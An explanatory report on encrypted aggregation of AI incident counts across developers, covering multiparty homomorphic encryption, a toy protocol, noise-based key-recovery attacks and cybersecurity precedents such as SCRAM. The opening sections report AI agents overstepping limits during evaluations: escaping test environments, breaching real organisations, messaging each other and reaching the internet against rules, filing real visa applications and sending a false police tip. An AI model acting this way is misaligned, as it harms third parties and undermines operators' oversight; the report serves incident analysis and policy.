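# Encrypted aggregation of AI incident reports across developers

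## Why AI developers keep incident reports private, and what cybersecurity offers

Encrypted aggregation lets organisations that do not trust one another add up their private numbers. Each organisation encrypts its own figure, a computer adds the encrypted figures, and the organisations jointly decrypt only the sum. Security researchers have built such systems to count cyberattacks. The same method could in principle count AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm, was misused or acted outside its instructions. Developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models, keep records of these incidents but mostly keep them private.

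Events in the summer of 2026 show why a shared count would be useful. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability for developers, was running exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target on a network with no internet connection. The network was connected by mistake, and models from several developers broke into the systems of real organisations. In August, The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that Irregular had published findings from its own investigation without giving the number of incidents, referring instead to "several" cases and "a handful". By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each acknowledged a case, and Irregular had declined to say whether there were others. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during an Irregular test, according to The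 Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). So in August an engineer at any of these four developers could know of their own company's case and read about a few more, but had no way to find out how common the failure was.

### The incidents of 2026

The disclosures began with a case that did not involve Irregular. In July, OpenAI was running a hacking test on its own agents (models that act on computers by themselves over many steps). The agents got out of the test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident".

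OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the earliest signs to May, when agents in training began leaving one another messages and reaching the internet against the rules. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. But when the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the significance of those observations was not apparent to the leaders handling the response. Even within one company, then, people responding to an incident could fail to benefit from earlier observations.

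OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations in three separate incidents, the earliest in April. On 27 July it notified Irregular, whose tests these were, and began contacting the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the unauthorised access.

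Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had done something similar. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August, along with a separate finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The Institute had identified 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of one of its exercises. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the other 17 involved another developer's. An incident involving a Meta model became public on 5 August, as Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies."

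Google was slower to disclose. Irregular said it notified all the relevant developers in late July, according to The Straits Times. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for a comment. It also describes how an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox.

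On 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its July review had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder incidents, in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had asked for, such as submitting a sensitive form or working around a restriction to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the break-ins. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts two of the cases. In one, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real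 form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the department in early October.

Much of this came out because one disclosure prompted another. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, Anthropic alerted Irregular, and Irregular was in touch with OpenAI within two days. If OpenAI had not made its announcement in July, Anthropic might not have looked at its April transcripts for months. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, notes that the public heard of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already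 had reporting requirements at the time.

### What an incident report contains, and why developers withhold it

An incident report is a structured record of one such event. Outsiders can compile only thin versions, like those in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. Its entry for the Hugging Face breach has an identifying number, a date (11 July), a list of the AI systems allegedly involved and links to a dozen published accounts.

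A developer's own file on an incident can be much more detailed. In October 2026, three US agencies (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST) issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents that arise while developers train and evaluate advanced agents. As Hoefer summarises it, the guidance calls for developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report before the system resumes work. It defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one.

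Near-misses are the records outsiders are least likely to see, since there is no victim to complain. They may also be the most useful in bulk, because together they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing and which safeguard usually catches it, while an accident shows only what failed once. These patterns are easier to find in a larger set of records, which is a reason to pool them across developers.

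Candour makes an incident report useful, but it also creates legal risk for the company that wrote it. A good report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want exactly this information. It is unclear how much liability companies face. Fischer and Presta note that the main US computer-crime statute requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to apply when no person directed the agent. But this uncertainty is unlikely to reassure a company's lawyers, and The Record raised possible issues under both computer misuse and data protection law.

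Developers keep some information private to protect others. In its October report, Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail on each case for the same reason. Protecting these organisations is a fair reason to withhold names and methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold numbers.

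Commercial motives are harder to document because companies seldom state them, but two can be inferred fairly safely from the 2026 disclosures. First, incident reports reveal unreleased work. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had to acknowledge internal research models that the public had not heard of. Second, reports invite comparison with rivals. In its July post, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed the ways in which its own incidents were "quite different", including that Claude had used an open path to the internet while OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown vulnerability. A developer that searches hard and publishes what it finds will also tend to look worse than one that does neither. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it kept looking.

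Timing is also difficult, because a company that reports early may have to retract what it said. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment (roughly, whether a model acts as its developers intend). It withdrew that reading in September, having judged that the models had reasoned in a biased way towards the conclusion that the real internet was a simulation. It also wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed. In Australia, OpenAI instead waited for its internal investigation to finish. Fischer and Presta write that it later apologised for the delay.

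The law does little to encourage sharing. State and EU rules define reportable incidents narrowly or unclearly. GovAI reports, for example, that Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below their threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU regime does not require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident with one another, so competitors may learn nothing from a report made to a regulator.

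### How cybersecurity organisations share threat records

Banks, telecoms companies and government departments have faced a similar problem for years. They exchange *cyber threat intelligence*, which is structured information about attackers, malicious software (malware), vulnerabilities and attacks. A typical record might hold the name of a piece of malware, the internet addresses its operators use and the date someone saw it. A company that receives the record can check its own systems for that malware and those addresses, and block them before an attack succeeds.

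Many organisations store and exchange these records on MISP (Malware Information Sharing Platform), an open-source platform. A member enters an event in its own copy of the database and can share it with chosen partners. It can also log a *sighting*, a note that it has observed a known threat on its own systems. Industries such as finance and telecommunications also have membership bodies called information sharing and analysis centres, which collect reports from companies in their sector and send warnings to the rest. The finance centre is called FS-ISAC.

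Senders can attach a marking from the Traffic Light Protocol to show how far a recipient may pass a record on. Red restricts it to the individual recipients. Amber allows them to share it with people in their organisation and its clients who need to know. Green allows sharing with the wider security community, and clear allows sharing with anyone. Senders must trust recipients to follow these markings, which do not help a company that does not want even the first recipient to read its record.

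Many companies are in that position. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) describes what members share as the tip of the iceberg, a small and unrepresentative part of what they know. The MISP database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, illustrates this. Each entry is an analyst's write-up, prepared for sharing after a first look at an event. It leaves out critically confidential details such as the internal addresses of the machines attacked.

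The paper connects this retention to the *free-rider problem*. Members of a sharing group benefit from everybody else's records whether or not they contribute. Contributing takes staff time and risks embarrassment, while the benefit goes almost entirely to others. Each member therefore does best by reading a lot and posting little, and if they all do this, there is little to read. Five of the paper's seven authors were at Tune Insight, a company that works on encrypted computation, so they had some interest in finding the existing arrangements inadequate. But the argument about incentives doesn't depend on their word, and the paper cites earlier studies that also attribute the problem more to human behaviour and incentives than to a lack of technical means.

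Making it less risky to contribute might change that incentive, but better markings or a better database will not change it much. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues cite research in which people were more motivated to share if the system was decentralised and kept their data private. The simplest use they propose for such a system is a count. Each organisation logs its intrusions in its own MISP database, with a date and a malware name from a common list, such as Locky or Emotet. The organisations would all like to know how many intrusions of each type the whole group has suffered, but none wants to show its log to anyone, because the log would reveal how badly intrusions have hit it. An organisation can use the group's count to tell whether it is an unusual target. If ransomware (malware that locks up files for payment) is rising across the group, it can strengthen its backups before it is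 attacked.

### Encrypted counts for AI incidents

In the AI version of the proposal, developers first agree on a list of incident categories. Each developer counts how many of its own reports fall into each category over a set period, such as a quarter, which gives a list of numbers called a *count vector*. It encrypts this list and shares only the encrypted version, keeping the reports themselves in-house. A computer adds the encrypted lists together, and the developers jointly decrypt the result and publish it.

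Suppose the category is "agent gained access to an outside system during a test" and four developers hold 4, 0, 7 and 2 such reports. The published figure is 13. The developer with seven learns that it accounts for more than half of the total and has reason to examine its test environments. The developer with none learns that the problem is real elsewhere, and might do what Anthropic did in July and go back through its transcripts, without having to wait for a competitor's public confession. Nobody learns from the published figure who had the seven, at least not directly. (With only four participants there is more to be worked out from a total than one might like.)

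Encrypted aggregation of AI incident reports is an extrapolation from cybersecurity. The precedents are systems for counting intrusions and estimating cyber risk, including a prototype called SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), which added up figures from several firms. Current AI policy proposals take other approaches. The October guidance from the three US agencies sets up channels for developers to report incidents and near-misses to government officials, who would read the reports. GovAI makes seven recommendations, none of which calls for encrypted totals. They include mandatory reporting of near-misses, independent investigation of serious cases and trial "safe harbours", which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

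The analogy is also weaker because a bank that logs a malware infection is recording something an outsider did to it, while a developer that counts control incidents is counting failures of its own product, some of which harmed other people. Hoefer points out that the federal guidance treats a computer system or its information as the target of a cybersecurity incident, and the AI system as the source of a control incident. Encryption can hide the developer's count from competitors, but a court can still order the company to produce the underlying reports, so a developer worried mainly about lawsuits has the same reason as before to write less down.

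## How several parties add encrypted counts

In encrypted aggregation, each developer hides its count behind a large random-looking mask. The masks add up along with the counts, and the developers remove the combined mask from the total without removing any individual mask. This technique is called *multiparty homomorphic encryption*. Homomorphic encryption lets anyone compute on encrypted numbers, or *ciphertexts*, and decrypting the result gives the same answer as computing on the original numbers. In the multiparty version, the participants split the secret key among themselves, and all of them must help decrypt.

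*Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Mouchet, 2023), a doctoral thesis from the Swiss university EPFL, sets out the version described here. Mouchet and two colleagues built it into Lattigo, an open-source software library that the threat-sharing system of Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues runs on. The computer that adds the counts holds no key and handles only ciphertexts, so a cloud company or one of the developers could run it.

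### The protocol, with a toy example

All the arithmetic is *modulo* a large number q, so numbers wrap round at q like the hours on a clock. A second number, t, limits the totals the system can handle to the range 0 to t − 1. Dividing q by t and rounding down gives a scaling factor, Δ = ⌊q/t⌋.

The example below has three developers, A, B and C, with counts of 4, 0 and 9. It uses q = 10,000 and t = 20, so Δ = 500. Parameters this small are insecure, but the steps are the same as in a real system.

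**Making the key.** Everybody knows a random number a, here 1234. Each developer i privately draws a small number sᵢ, its key share, and a small error eᵢ. It then publishes

pᵢ = −a·sᵢ + eᵢ

Developer A has key share 2 and error 1, so it publishes −2468 + 1 = −2467, which wraps round to 7533. Adding up everyone's pᵢ gives the *collective public key* p = −a·s + e, where s is the sum of the key shares and e is the sum of the errors. Anyone can encrypt with p, but decrypting requires s, which nobody ever computes.

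**Encrypting.** To encrypt its count mᵢ, a developer draws three fresh small numbers, u, e₀ and e₁, and computes a pair:

(c₀, c₁) = (p·u + e₀ + Δ·mᵢ, a·u + e₁)

The first half is the count multiplied by Δ, plus the mask p·u + e₀, which hides it. The key holders will need the second half to remove the mask. A draws u = 1, e₀ = 1 and e₁ = 0. Its first half is 7533 + 1 + 2000 = 9534, and its second half is 1234.

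**Adding.** The computer adds all the first halves together, then all the second halves. In the example the result is (4033, 1236).

**Decrypting.** Each developer multiplies its key share by the second half of the summed ciphertext, adds some fresh noise, and publishes the result as its decryption share:

dᵢ = sᵢ·c₁ + noise

Anyone can now add the decryption shares to c₀, divide by Δ and round to the nearest whole number.

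| | A | B | C | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key share | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 (nobody computes this) |
| Key error | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Published key piece | 7533 | 8765 | 1235 | 7533 |
| Count | 4 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| u, e₀, e₁ | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 1 | 1, −1, 1 | |
| Ciphertext | (9534, 1234) | (2467, 8767) | (2032, 1235) | (4033, 1236) |
| Decryption noise | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Decryption share | 2473 | 1234 | 8765 | 2472 |

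(The collective key equals A's own piece only because B's and C's pieces happen to cancel.)

Adding 2472 to 4033 gives 6505, and 6505/500 = 13.01, which rounds to 13. If C refuses to help, the others get 4033 + 2473 + 1234 = 7740, and 7740/500 = 15.48, which rounds to 15 instead of 13. At realistic sizes the missing share would look random, and the result would be useless.

To see why the mask comes off, substitute the formulas into one another. The terms containing a·s·u cancel, and what remains is

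c₀ + s·c₁ = Δ·m + (e·u + e₀ + s·e₁)

where m, u, e₀ and e₁ now stand for the sums over all developers. The bracket contains only small numbers. In the example it comes to 1 + 0 + 4 = 5, which is why the developers got 6505 and not 6500.

### Why the errors have to be there, and have to stay small

The security depends on the errors. Without them the public key would be p = −a·s, and anyone could work out s by division. In the toy example the errors don't help much, because an attacker can try every small value of s. Trying s = 2 gives 7533 + 2468 = 10,001, which wraps round to 1, and the attacker can tell from such a small remainder that the guess is right.

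In a real system, a, s and the errors are each a list of thousands of numbers. An attacker has thousands of equations in thousands of unknowns, and every equation is slightly wrong. Solving equations normally involves combining them, but this also combines the errors, until they are too large for the attacker to recover the answer. Cryptographers call this problem *ring learning with errors*. They assume it is hard but have not proved it, though it is mathematically linked to a well-studied problem about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Mouchet's settings aim for 128-bit security, which means the best known attack would take roughly 2¹²⁸ steps.

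The same assumption protects the ciphertexts, whose two halves look like random numbers to anyone without the key. Because each encryption uses a fresh u, e₀ and e₁, two encryptions of zero also look unrelated. This matters because many incident categories will have a count of zero in most quarters, and an outsider should not be able to tell which.

But the total error must also stay below Δ/2, which is 250 in the example, or rounding gives a neighbouring number and the published total is wrong. The published total is also wrong if the true total is t or more, because it wraps round. With t = 20, a true total of 23 would come out as 3.

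Neither limit is tight in practice. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González, 2026; first published at a 2024 conference) gives a worst-case formula for the error in a sum. For four developers and lists of 8,192 numbers, with the error size used in the paper, the worst-case error is about five million. Mouchet's settings for lists of that length use a q of 218 bits, or 66 digits. With t at 65,537, Δ has more than 60 digits, so it is far larger than the error.

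### Thousands of categories in one ciphertext

The long lists that make the scheme secure also let a developer encrypt all its categories at once. Each list holds the coefficients of a polynomial, and the developer puts one category's count in each coefficient. A developer with 4 incidents in the first category, none in the second and 2 in the third encodes them as 4 + 0x + 2x². If another developer encodes 1 + 3x + 0x², the sum is 5 + 3x + 2x², so each category adds up separately. Multiplications such as p·u mix the coefficients, but only within the mask, which decryption removes.

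A ciphertext that encrypts a list of 8,192 numbers can hold one count for each of 8,192 categories. In Mouchet's measurements, it takes up 0.52 megabytes and carries 32.8 kilobytes of data. A developer with only twenty categories would still send the full half megabyte, with nearly all of the list unused, but this is no burden for a quarterly report.

The computation is quick too. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues used Lattigo to simulate sixteen participants adding lists of 1,638,400 numbers each. The whole run took 3.9 seconds on a single processor thread. Each participant's list needed a hundred ciphertexts, whereas a list of incident categories would fit in one.

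Addition is the least demanding operation under this kind of encryption. Multiplying encrypted numbers, or moving them between positions in a list, requires extra public keys that the participants have to generate together. A group that only wants totals can skip these keys. In one of Mouchet's tests, the keys for moving numbers made up about three quarters of the setup overhead.

The totals are also exact, because the scheme described here, called BFV after its inventors, works on whole numbers. CKKS, a popular alternative, works on decimals and gives approximate results. In *Collaborative Privacy-Preserving Analysis of Oncological Data using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*, Geva, Gusev and colleagues (2023) ran encrypted statistics on the records of cancer patients. Their frequency counts, for which they used BFV, were exact, while their averages and survival curves had tiny errors.

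### Sending the total to one reader

In the basic protocol, anyone who sees the decryption shares can work out the total. The developers might instead want only one party, such as a regulator or a research institute, to learn the total.

Mouchet's solution is to re-encrypt the total under the reader's key without decrypting it along the way. The reader makes an ordinary key pair and publishes the public part, (p′, a′). Each developer draws a fresh small uᵢ and publishes a pair in place of its usual decryption share:

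(sᵢ·c₁ + uᵢ·p′ + noise, uᵢ·a′ + error)

The computer adds all the first parts to c₀. In one step, this replaces the developers' collective mask with one that only the reader can remove. The sum of the second parts becomes the second half of the new ciphertext. The reader multiplies this second half by its secret key, adds the first half, divides by Δ and rounds. The reader needs no private channel to any developer and can collect the ciphertext at any time.

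The developers do not learn the total either, unless the reader tells them. Without it, they lose the main benefit of taking part, which is a figure to compare their own count with.

*PRIDA*, by Bozdemir, Özdemir and Önen, gives contributors finer control by letting each one choose which of several possible readers may receive a result that includes its data. A reader gets a result only if enough contributors have agreed. AI developers might use a similar system to let a safety institute see totals that they would not give to an insurer. However, the design needs two separate computers whose operators do not collude.

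### Collusion, bad behaviour and absent members

Mouchet proves the protocol secure against *semi-honest* participants, who follow the rules but try to learn whatever they can from the messages they see. Under this assumption, even if all but one of the N developers pool their keys and data, they learn nothing about the last developer's count beyond what they could deduce from the total and their own counts. The proof shows that someone who knew only the colluders' data and the final result could fabricate messages that the colluders could not tell from the real ones, so the colluders can't learn anything more from the real messages.

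In the example, B and C could not decrypt A's ciphertext even if they combined their key shares. But they could subtract their own counts, 0 and 9, from the published total of 13 to get A's count of 4. No encryption method can prevent this, because the leak comes from publishing the total.

Calling the parties "semi-honest" assumes, among other things, that they all decrypt the right ciphertext. If the computer sent out A's ciphertext labelled as the sum, and all three developers returned decryption shares, A's count would become public. Because the ciphertexts can safely be public, each developer can easily guard against this by adding them up itself and checking the result before it releases its share.

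A participant can also stop halfway. The last developer to publish its share already has everyone else's, so it can work out the total and then withhold its own share. Sending the total to an outside reader removes this advantage, because the developer would obtain only a ciphertext it cannot read. Mouchet also describes a follow-up system, PELTA, in which each participant proves that it followed its steps correctly, though such a proof would not show that the count it encrypted was true.

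A developer is more likely to be absent than to commit sabotage. It can go offline after sending its ciphertext, while the computer adds the counts, but it has to come back for the decryption. If it has left for good, perhaps because it fell out with the others, nobody can decrypt the total. The remaining members then have to make a new key and encrypt their counts again, which is annoying but not much work for a handful of companies.

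Mouchet's thesis also describes a version in which any T of the N members can decrypt. Each member splits its key share into N pieces using Shamir secret sharing, in which any T pieces are enough to rebuild the original, and privately gives one piece to each member. To decrypt, the members first establish who is online. Each then multiplies its own key material by the large numbers needed to combine the shares, and adds noise afterwards. If members published noisy decryption shares and combined them later, the multiplication would amplify the noise and ruin the result. Adding this version to Lattigo took fewer than a hundred lines of code.

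This makes the system more reliable but less private. With four developers and T = 3, the count can continue if one drops out, but any three can together decrypt the fourth's submission. Companies that joined because they did not trust their competitors may prefer to require all four developers, even if that means occasionally losing a quarter's count.

### Attacks that use the decryption noise

Research from 2024 shows that a system can leak its whole secret key if developers add too little noise to their decryption shares. The toy example, where the noise adds up to zero, doesn't show why it matters.

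Every decryption reveals a little about the errors inside the ciphertext, and anyone who learns those errors exactly can solve for the key. Cryptographers have known since 2021 that this is a problem for approximate schemes such as CKKS. *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes* (Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, 2024) showed that exact schemes such as BFV are vulnerable too. Cryptographers had generally believed that rounding protected exact schemes by removing the errors before anyone saw them.

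The toy numbers show how their attack works. Take B's ciphertext, (2467, 8767), which encrypts zero and contains a hidden error of 1. The attacker repeatedly adds this ciphertext to itself and asks for each result to be decrypted. The answer should always be 0, but the error grows with every copy. At 250 copies it reaches Δ/2 and the answer flips to 1. An error of 5 would have caused the flip at 50 copies, so the attacker knows that the error was 1 or −1. This gives an exact equation for the key, 2467 + 8767·s = 1, whose solution is s = 2. (With −1 the solution is 7796, which is far too large to be a key.) In a real system the attacker has to repeat this to collect thousands of equations.

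The attacker follows the protocol throughout, encrypting and adding honestly and requesting decryptions only of valid ciphertexts. In a single-key system, it would need some way to get ciphertexts decrypted, but members of a multiparty system routinely take part in joint decryption, so Checri and colleagues regard every member as a potential attacker.

The attack on Lattigo's multiparty mode, with five parties and version 5's default noise setting, recovered the full key in 18 minutes and 20 seconds, using about 1.1 million decryptions. The library's example settings used much larger noise, but its size was fixed, and a slower version of the attack still worked. The attack fails when the noise is scaled to the errors it must hide. The usual rule for 128-bit security makes the noise about 2⁶⁴ times larger than the error in the ciphertext.

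Cheon, Choe and colleagues, in *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, independently found the same weakness and broke the default BFV settings of another library, OpenFHE. They attribute the mistaken belief that exact schemes were safe to a proof which assumed that decryption practically never fails. Software libraries accept a small failure rate, often around one in a trillion, to save computing time. Honest users will never notice failures this rare, but an attacker can deliberately look for them.

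If a group of AI developers decrypted one total per quarter, 1.1 million decryptions would take them more than 250,000 years. A better attack might need fewer, because each decryption returns thousands of coefficients and Checri and colleagues point out that such an attack could use them all. But developers who check that they are decrypting only the agreed sum would refuse the attacker's requests anyway.

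They should still add the full noise, since it adds little overhead for sums. In the earlier example with four developers, the worst-case error grows from five million to about 2⁸⁸ once everyone has added noise of the recommended size. With t at 65,537, q needs about 106 bits to keep this error below Δ/2, and Mouchet's settings already provide 218. The overhead is greater for systems that multiply encrypted numbers, where Checri and colleagues typically saw computation increase by 50% to 100%, and by up to 400% in the worst cases.

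Researchers have since disagreed about how much noise is necessary. Mouchet cites later work suggesting that much less would give the same security. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues use a looser definition of security, suited to groups that compute only one agreed function, but they keep the large noise and leave reducing it to future work. Checri and colleagues expect the extra noise to spoil the precision of CKKS, while Morona-Mínguez and colleagues calculate that CKKS does about as well as BFV for averages. BFV is still the natural choice for incident counts because its rounding removes the noise.

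### Simpler ways to add

There are at least four other ways for developers to get the same total, and all of them are easier to explain.

The simplest method is to use a *trusted third party*. Every developer sends its counts to an accountant, an industry body or a government office, which adds them up and publishes the total. This costs almost nothing and still works if a developer doesn't take part. But the third party sees every developer's counts. Someone could hack it, a court could order it to hand over the figures, and its staff might later work for a rival developer.

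*Secure hardware* replaces the trusted organisation with a trusted chip. Developers send encrypted counts to a sealed-off area of a processor, which decrypts them, adds them and releases only the total. Before sending anything, each developer can check remotely that the chip is running the agreed program. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues object that users have to trust the manufacturer, that researchers keep finding holes in the most widely used chips (Intel's SGX in particular), and that patching these is slow and costly. Their objections date from 2022 and suit their commercial interest, but the approach does require trusting the manufacturer.

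A *single-key scheme* is homomorphic encryption without the splitting of the key. The classic example is Paillier, in which multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of their contents. A Paillier ciphertext takes up less than a kilobyte, so for a short list of categories it is much more compact than Lattigo's half megabyte. The difficulty is who should hold the key. Whoever has it can decrypt any individual count they get hold of, so the key holder and the computer doing the adding must not collude. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues point out that many published designs give the same secret key to all participants. Among competitors, this would mean that one leak from the computer exposed everyone. (Paillier also has versions that split the key, which avoid this problem and bring back the need for joint decryption.)

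The strongest alternative is *secret sharing*, in which each developer splits its count into random-looking pieces and sends them to different computers. With two computers and arithmetic modulo 10,000, A might split its 4 into 7312 and 2692, which add up to 10,004 and wrap round to 4. B splits its 0 into 1580 and 8420, and C splits its 9 into 5046 and 4963. The first computer adds the pieces it received, modulo 10,000, and gets 3938. The second does the same and gets 6075. These add up to 10,013, which wraps round to 13, the total of the three counts.

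Each computer on its own holds only random numbers, so its operator can learn nothing about the counts from them, however much computing power the operator has. This secrecy does not rest on any unproved assumption. The method also has no errors to keep small and no decryption noise to set correctly. Prio, a system that Bozdemir and colleagues describe, adds up users' data in this way. However, the two operators can reconstruct every count if they collude.

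| Method | Whom a developer has to trust | Cost | If someone drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiparty homomorphic encryption | Nobody else with its count, as long as all follow the protocol | About 0.5 MB per submission; specialist software | The total stays locked until the member returns, unless the group chose a T-of-N key |
| Secret sharing with two computers | The two operators, not to collude | A few bytes per count; a private line to each computer | An absent developer is left out of the total; a failed computer means sending the pieces again |
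| Single-key scheme such as Paillier | The key holder and the adding computer, not to collude | Under 1 kB per ciphertext | Only the loss of the key holder matters |
| Secure hardware | The chip's manufacturer | Ordinary computing on special chips | An absent developer is left out of the total |
| Trusted third party | The third party, with every count | Almost nothing | An absent developer is left out of the total |

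Plain sums don't mathematically need homomorphic encryption. With secret sharing, each computer can just add up what it receives. Mouchet objects that secret sharing needs a lot of communication, many rounds of messages and a fresh supply of specially prepared random numbers for each calculation, but all of these needs come from multiplication, which a plain sum doesn't involve. In one of Mouchet's tests, which did involve multiplication, eight parties using secret sharing each exchanged about 120 megabytes, compared with 44 for homomorphic encryption. With two parties, secret sharing needed less, at 8 megabytes against 44.

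Mouchet's stronger objection is that secret sharing often relies on two operators who do not collude, and participants may not find two they all trust. But a small group can do without operators. Each developer splits its count into as many pieces as there are members, keeps one and sends one to each other member. Everyone then publishes the sum of the pieces they hold. For four developers, this takes twelve private messages per quarter. As with the encrypted version, the method resists collusion by all but one member, but absences are a problem. If a member drops out after the pieces have gone out, part of the total is lost.

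Compared with secret sharing, homomorphic encryption mostly adds convenience. The developers need no private channels to one another, one untrusted computer can do all the adding, and they can use the same key every quarter. Homomorphic encryption also allows more complex calculations, such as training a shared model to predict which incidents will turn out to be serious, and Mouchet's objections to secret sharing do apply to those. A few developers who only wanted quarterly totals would do better to start with secret sharing, because their own engineers could check every step and they would have no noise settings to get wrong.

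## What cybersecurity systems have built and measured

Researchers have built systems that use encryption or secret sharing to add up cybersecurity records. One, SCRAM, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has added up real companies' losses. The published tests of three others (SACTI, PRACIS and the MISP-based framework of Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues) used synthetic, random or public data. Those tests show that the software works and how fast it runs, but not whether organisations would contribute honest figures or learn anything from the totals.

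| System | Method | Data in its published tests | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRAM (MIT, from 2020) | Homomorphic encryption; every participant's key needed | Real losses and defences | 7 companies; later 84 municipalities and 25 firms |
| MISP framework (Tune Insight and partners, 2022) | Multiparty homomorphic encryption | Synthetic counts; public data for model training | Up to 10 simulated |
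| SACTI (TNO, 2022 to 2025) | Secret sharing | Random numbers | Up to 20 simulated |
| PRACIS (Carlos III University of Madrid, 2017) | Single-key homomorphic encryption | Test messages | None; one machine |

### SCRAM and its seven companies

*SCRAM* (2020), by de Castro, Lo and colleagues, presents the platform and its first results. The seven participating companies averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains that the researchers chose such large firms because they could spare staff to help design the questions and collect the answers internally. Many of the companies the researchers considered were interested but wanted to see the first results before contributing.

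Each company recorded which of nearly 200 standard security measures it had in place, using a list from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit. It also listed all its financial losses from cyberattacks over two years and the measures whose failure had contributed to each loss. Someone had to enter all this by hand on *air-gapped* machines (computers with no network connection). A central server then added up the encrypted figures, and the companies jointly decrypted the total.

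The companies contributed about 50 incidents. Three kinds of failure had the largest total losses, each above $1 million:

- failure to prevent malware attacks, where companies still relied heavily on backups and on reminding employees not to click on suspicious emails
- communication over unauthorised *ports*, the numbered channels that carry different kinds of network traffic
- poor management of logs, the records of computer activity that security teams use to work out what happened in an attack

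The result about ports is the most interesting, because every company had said that it blocked unauthorised ports. A company looking only at its own records might have blamed one such loss on bad luck, but the pooled figures showed that the problem was still costing the group a lot of money. The researchers couldn't determine why, because they couldn't open a company's file and check. The companies' blocks may have had gaps, or the companies may have overstated their defences.

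The ranking is also based on only 50 incidents, so one very expensive attack can push a measure to the top. Taylor Reynolds, one of SCRAM's designers, told MIT News that the team would need 70 or 80 companies to put a dollar figure on the risk of a particular defence failing.

Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues report that one of the companies formatted its data wrongly. In an ordinary survey, an analyst would open the file and fix the problem, but an analyst can't do this with encrypted inputs. If a company's figures all sit one row too low, for example, the server adds the company's malware losses to the wrong measure, and the total may still look plausible.

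The formatting error may also explain why accounts of this round differ. MIT News describes seven companies and 50 incidents, while Vumetric's *MIT scientists unveil cybersecurity aggregation platform to gauge effective measures* (2020) gives six firms, 49 incidents and 171 security measures for the computation itself. A later paper by members of the MIT group also gives six firms.

### What the later SCRAM rounds added

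*Mind the Gap* (Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, 2024) describes a later, larger round of SCRAM with 25 US firms that belonged to one industry's threat-sharing organisation. The paper does not name the organisation because the results are sensitive. The firms' combined annual revenue was just over $23 billion, less than the average for a single company in the 2020 round.

The new questionnaire was much shorter. Each firm rated how fully it had implemented 22 security controls, on a four-step scale. It also reported how many incidents had cost it more than $5,000 between January 2021 and June 2023, their total cost, and up to five controls that had failed in each.

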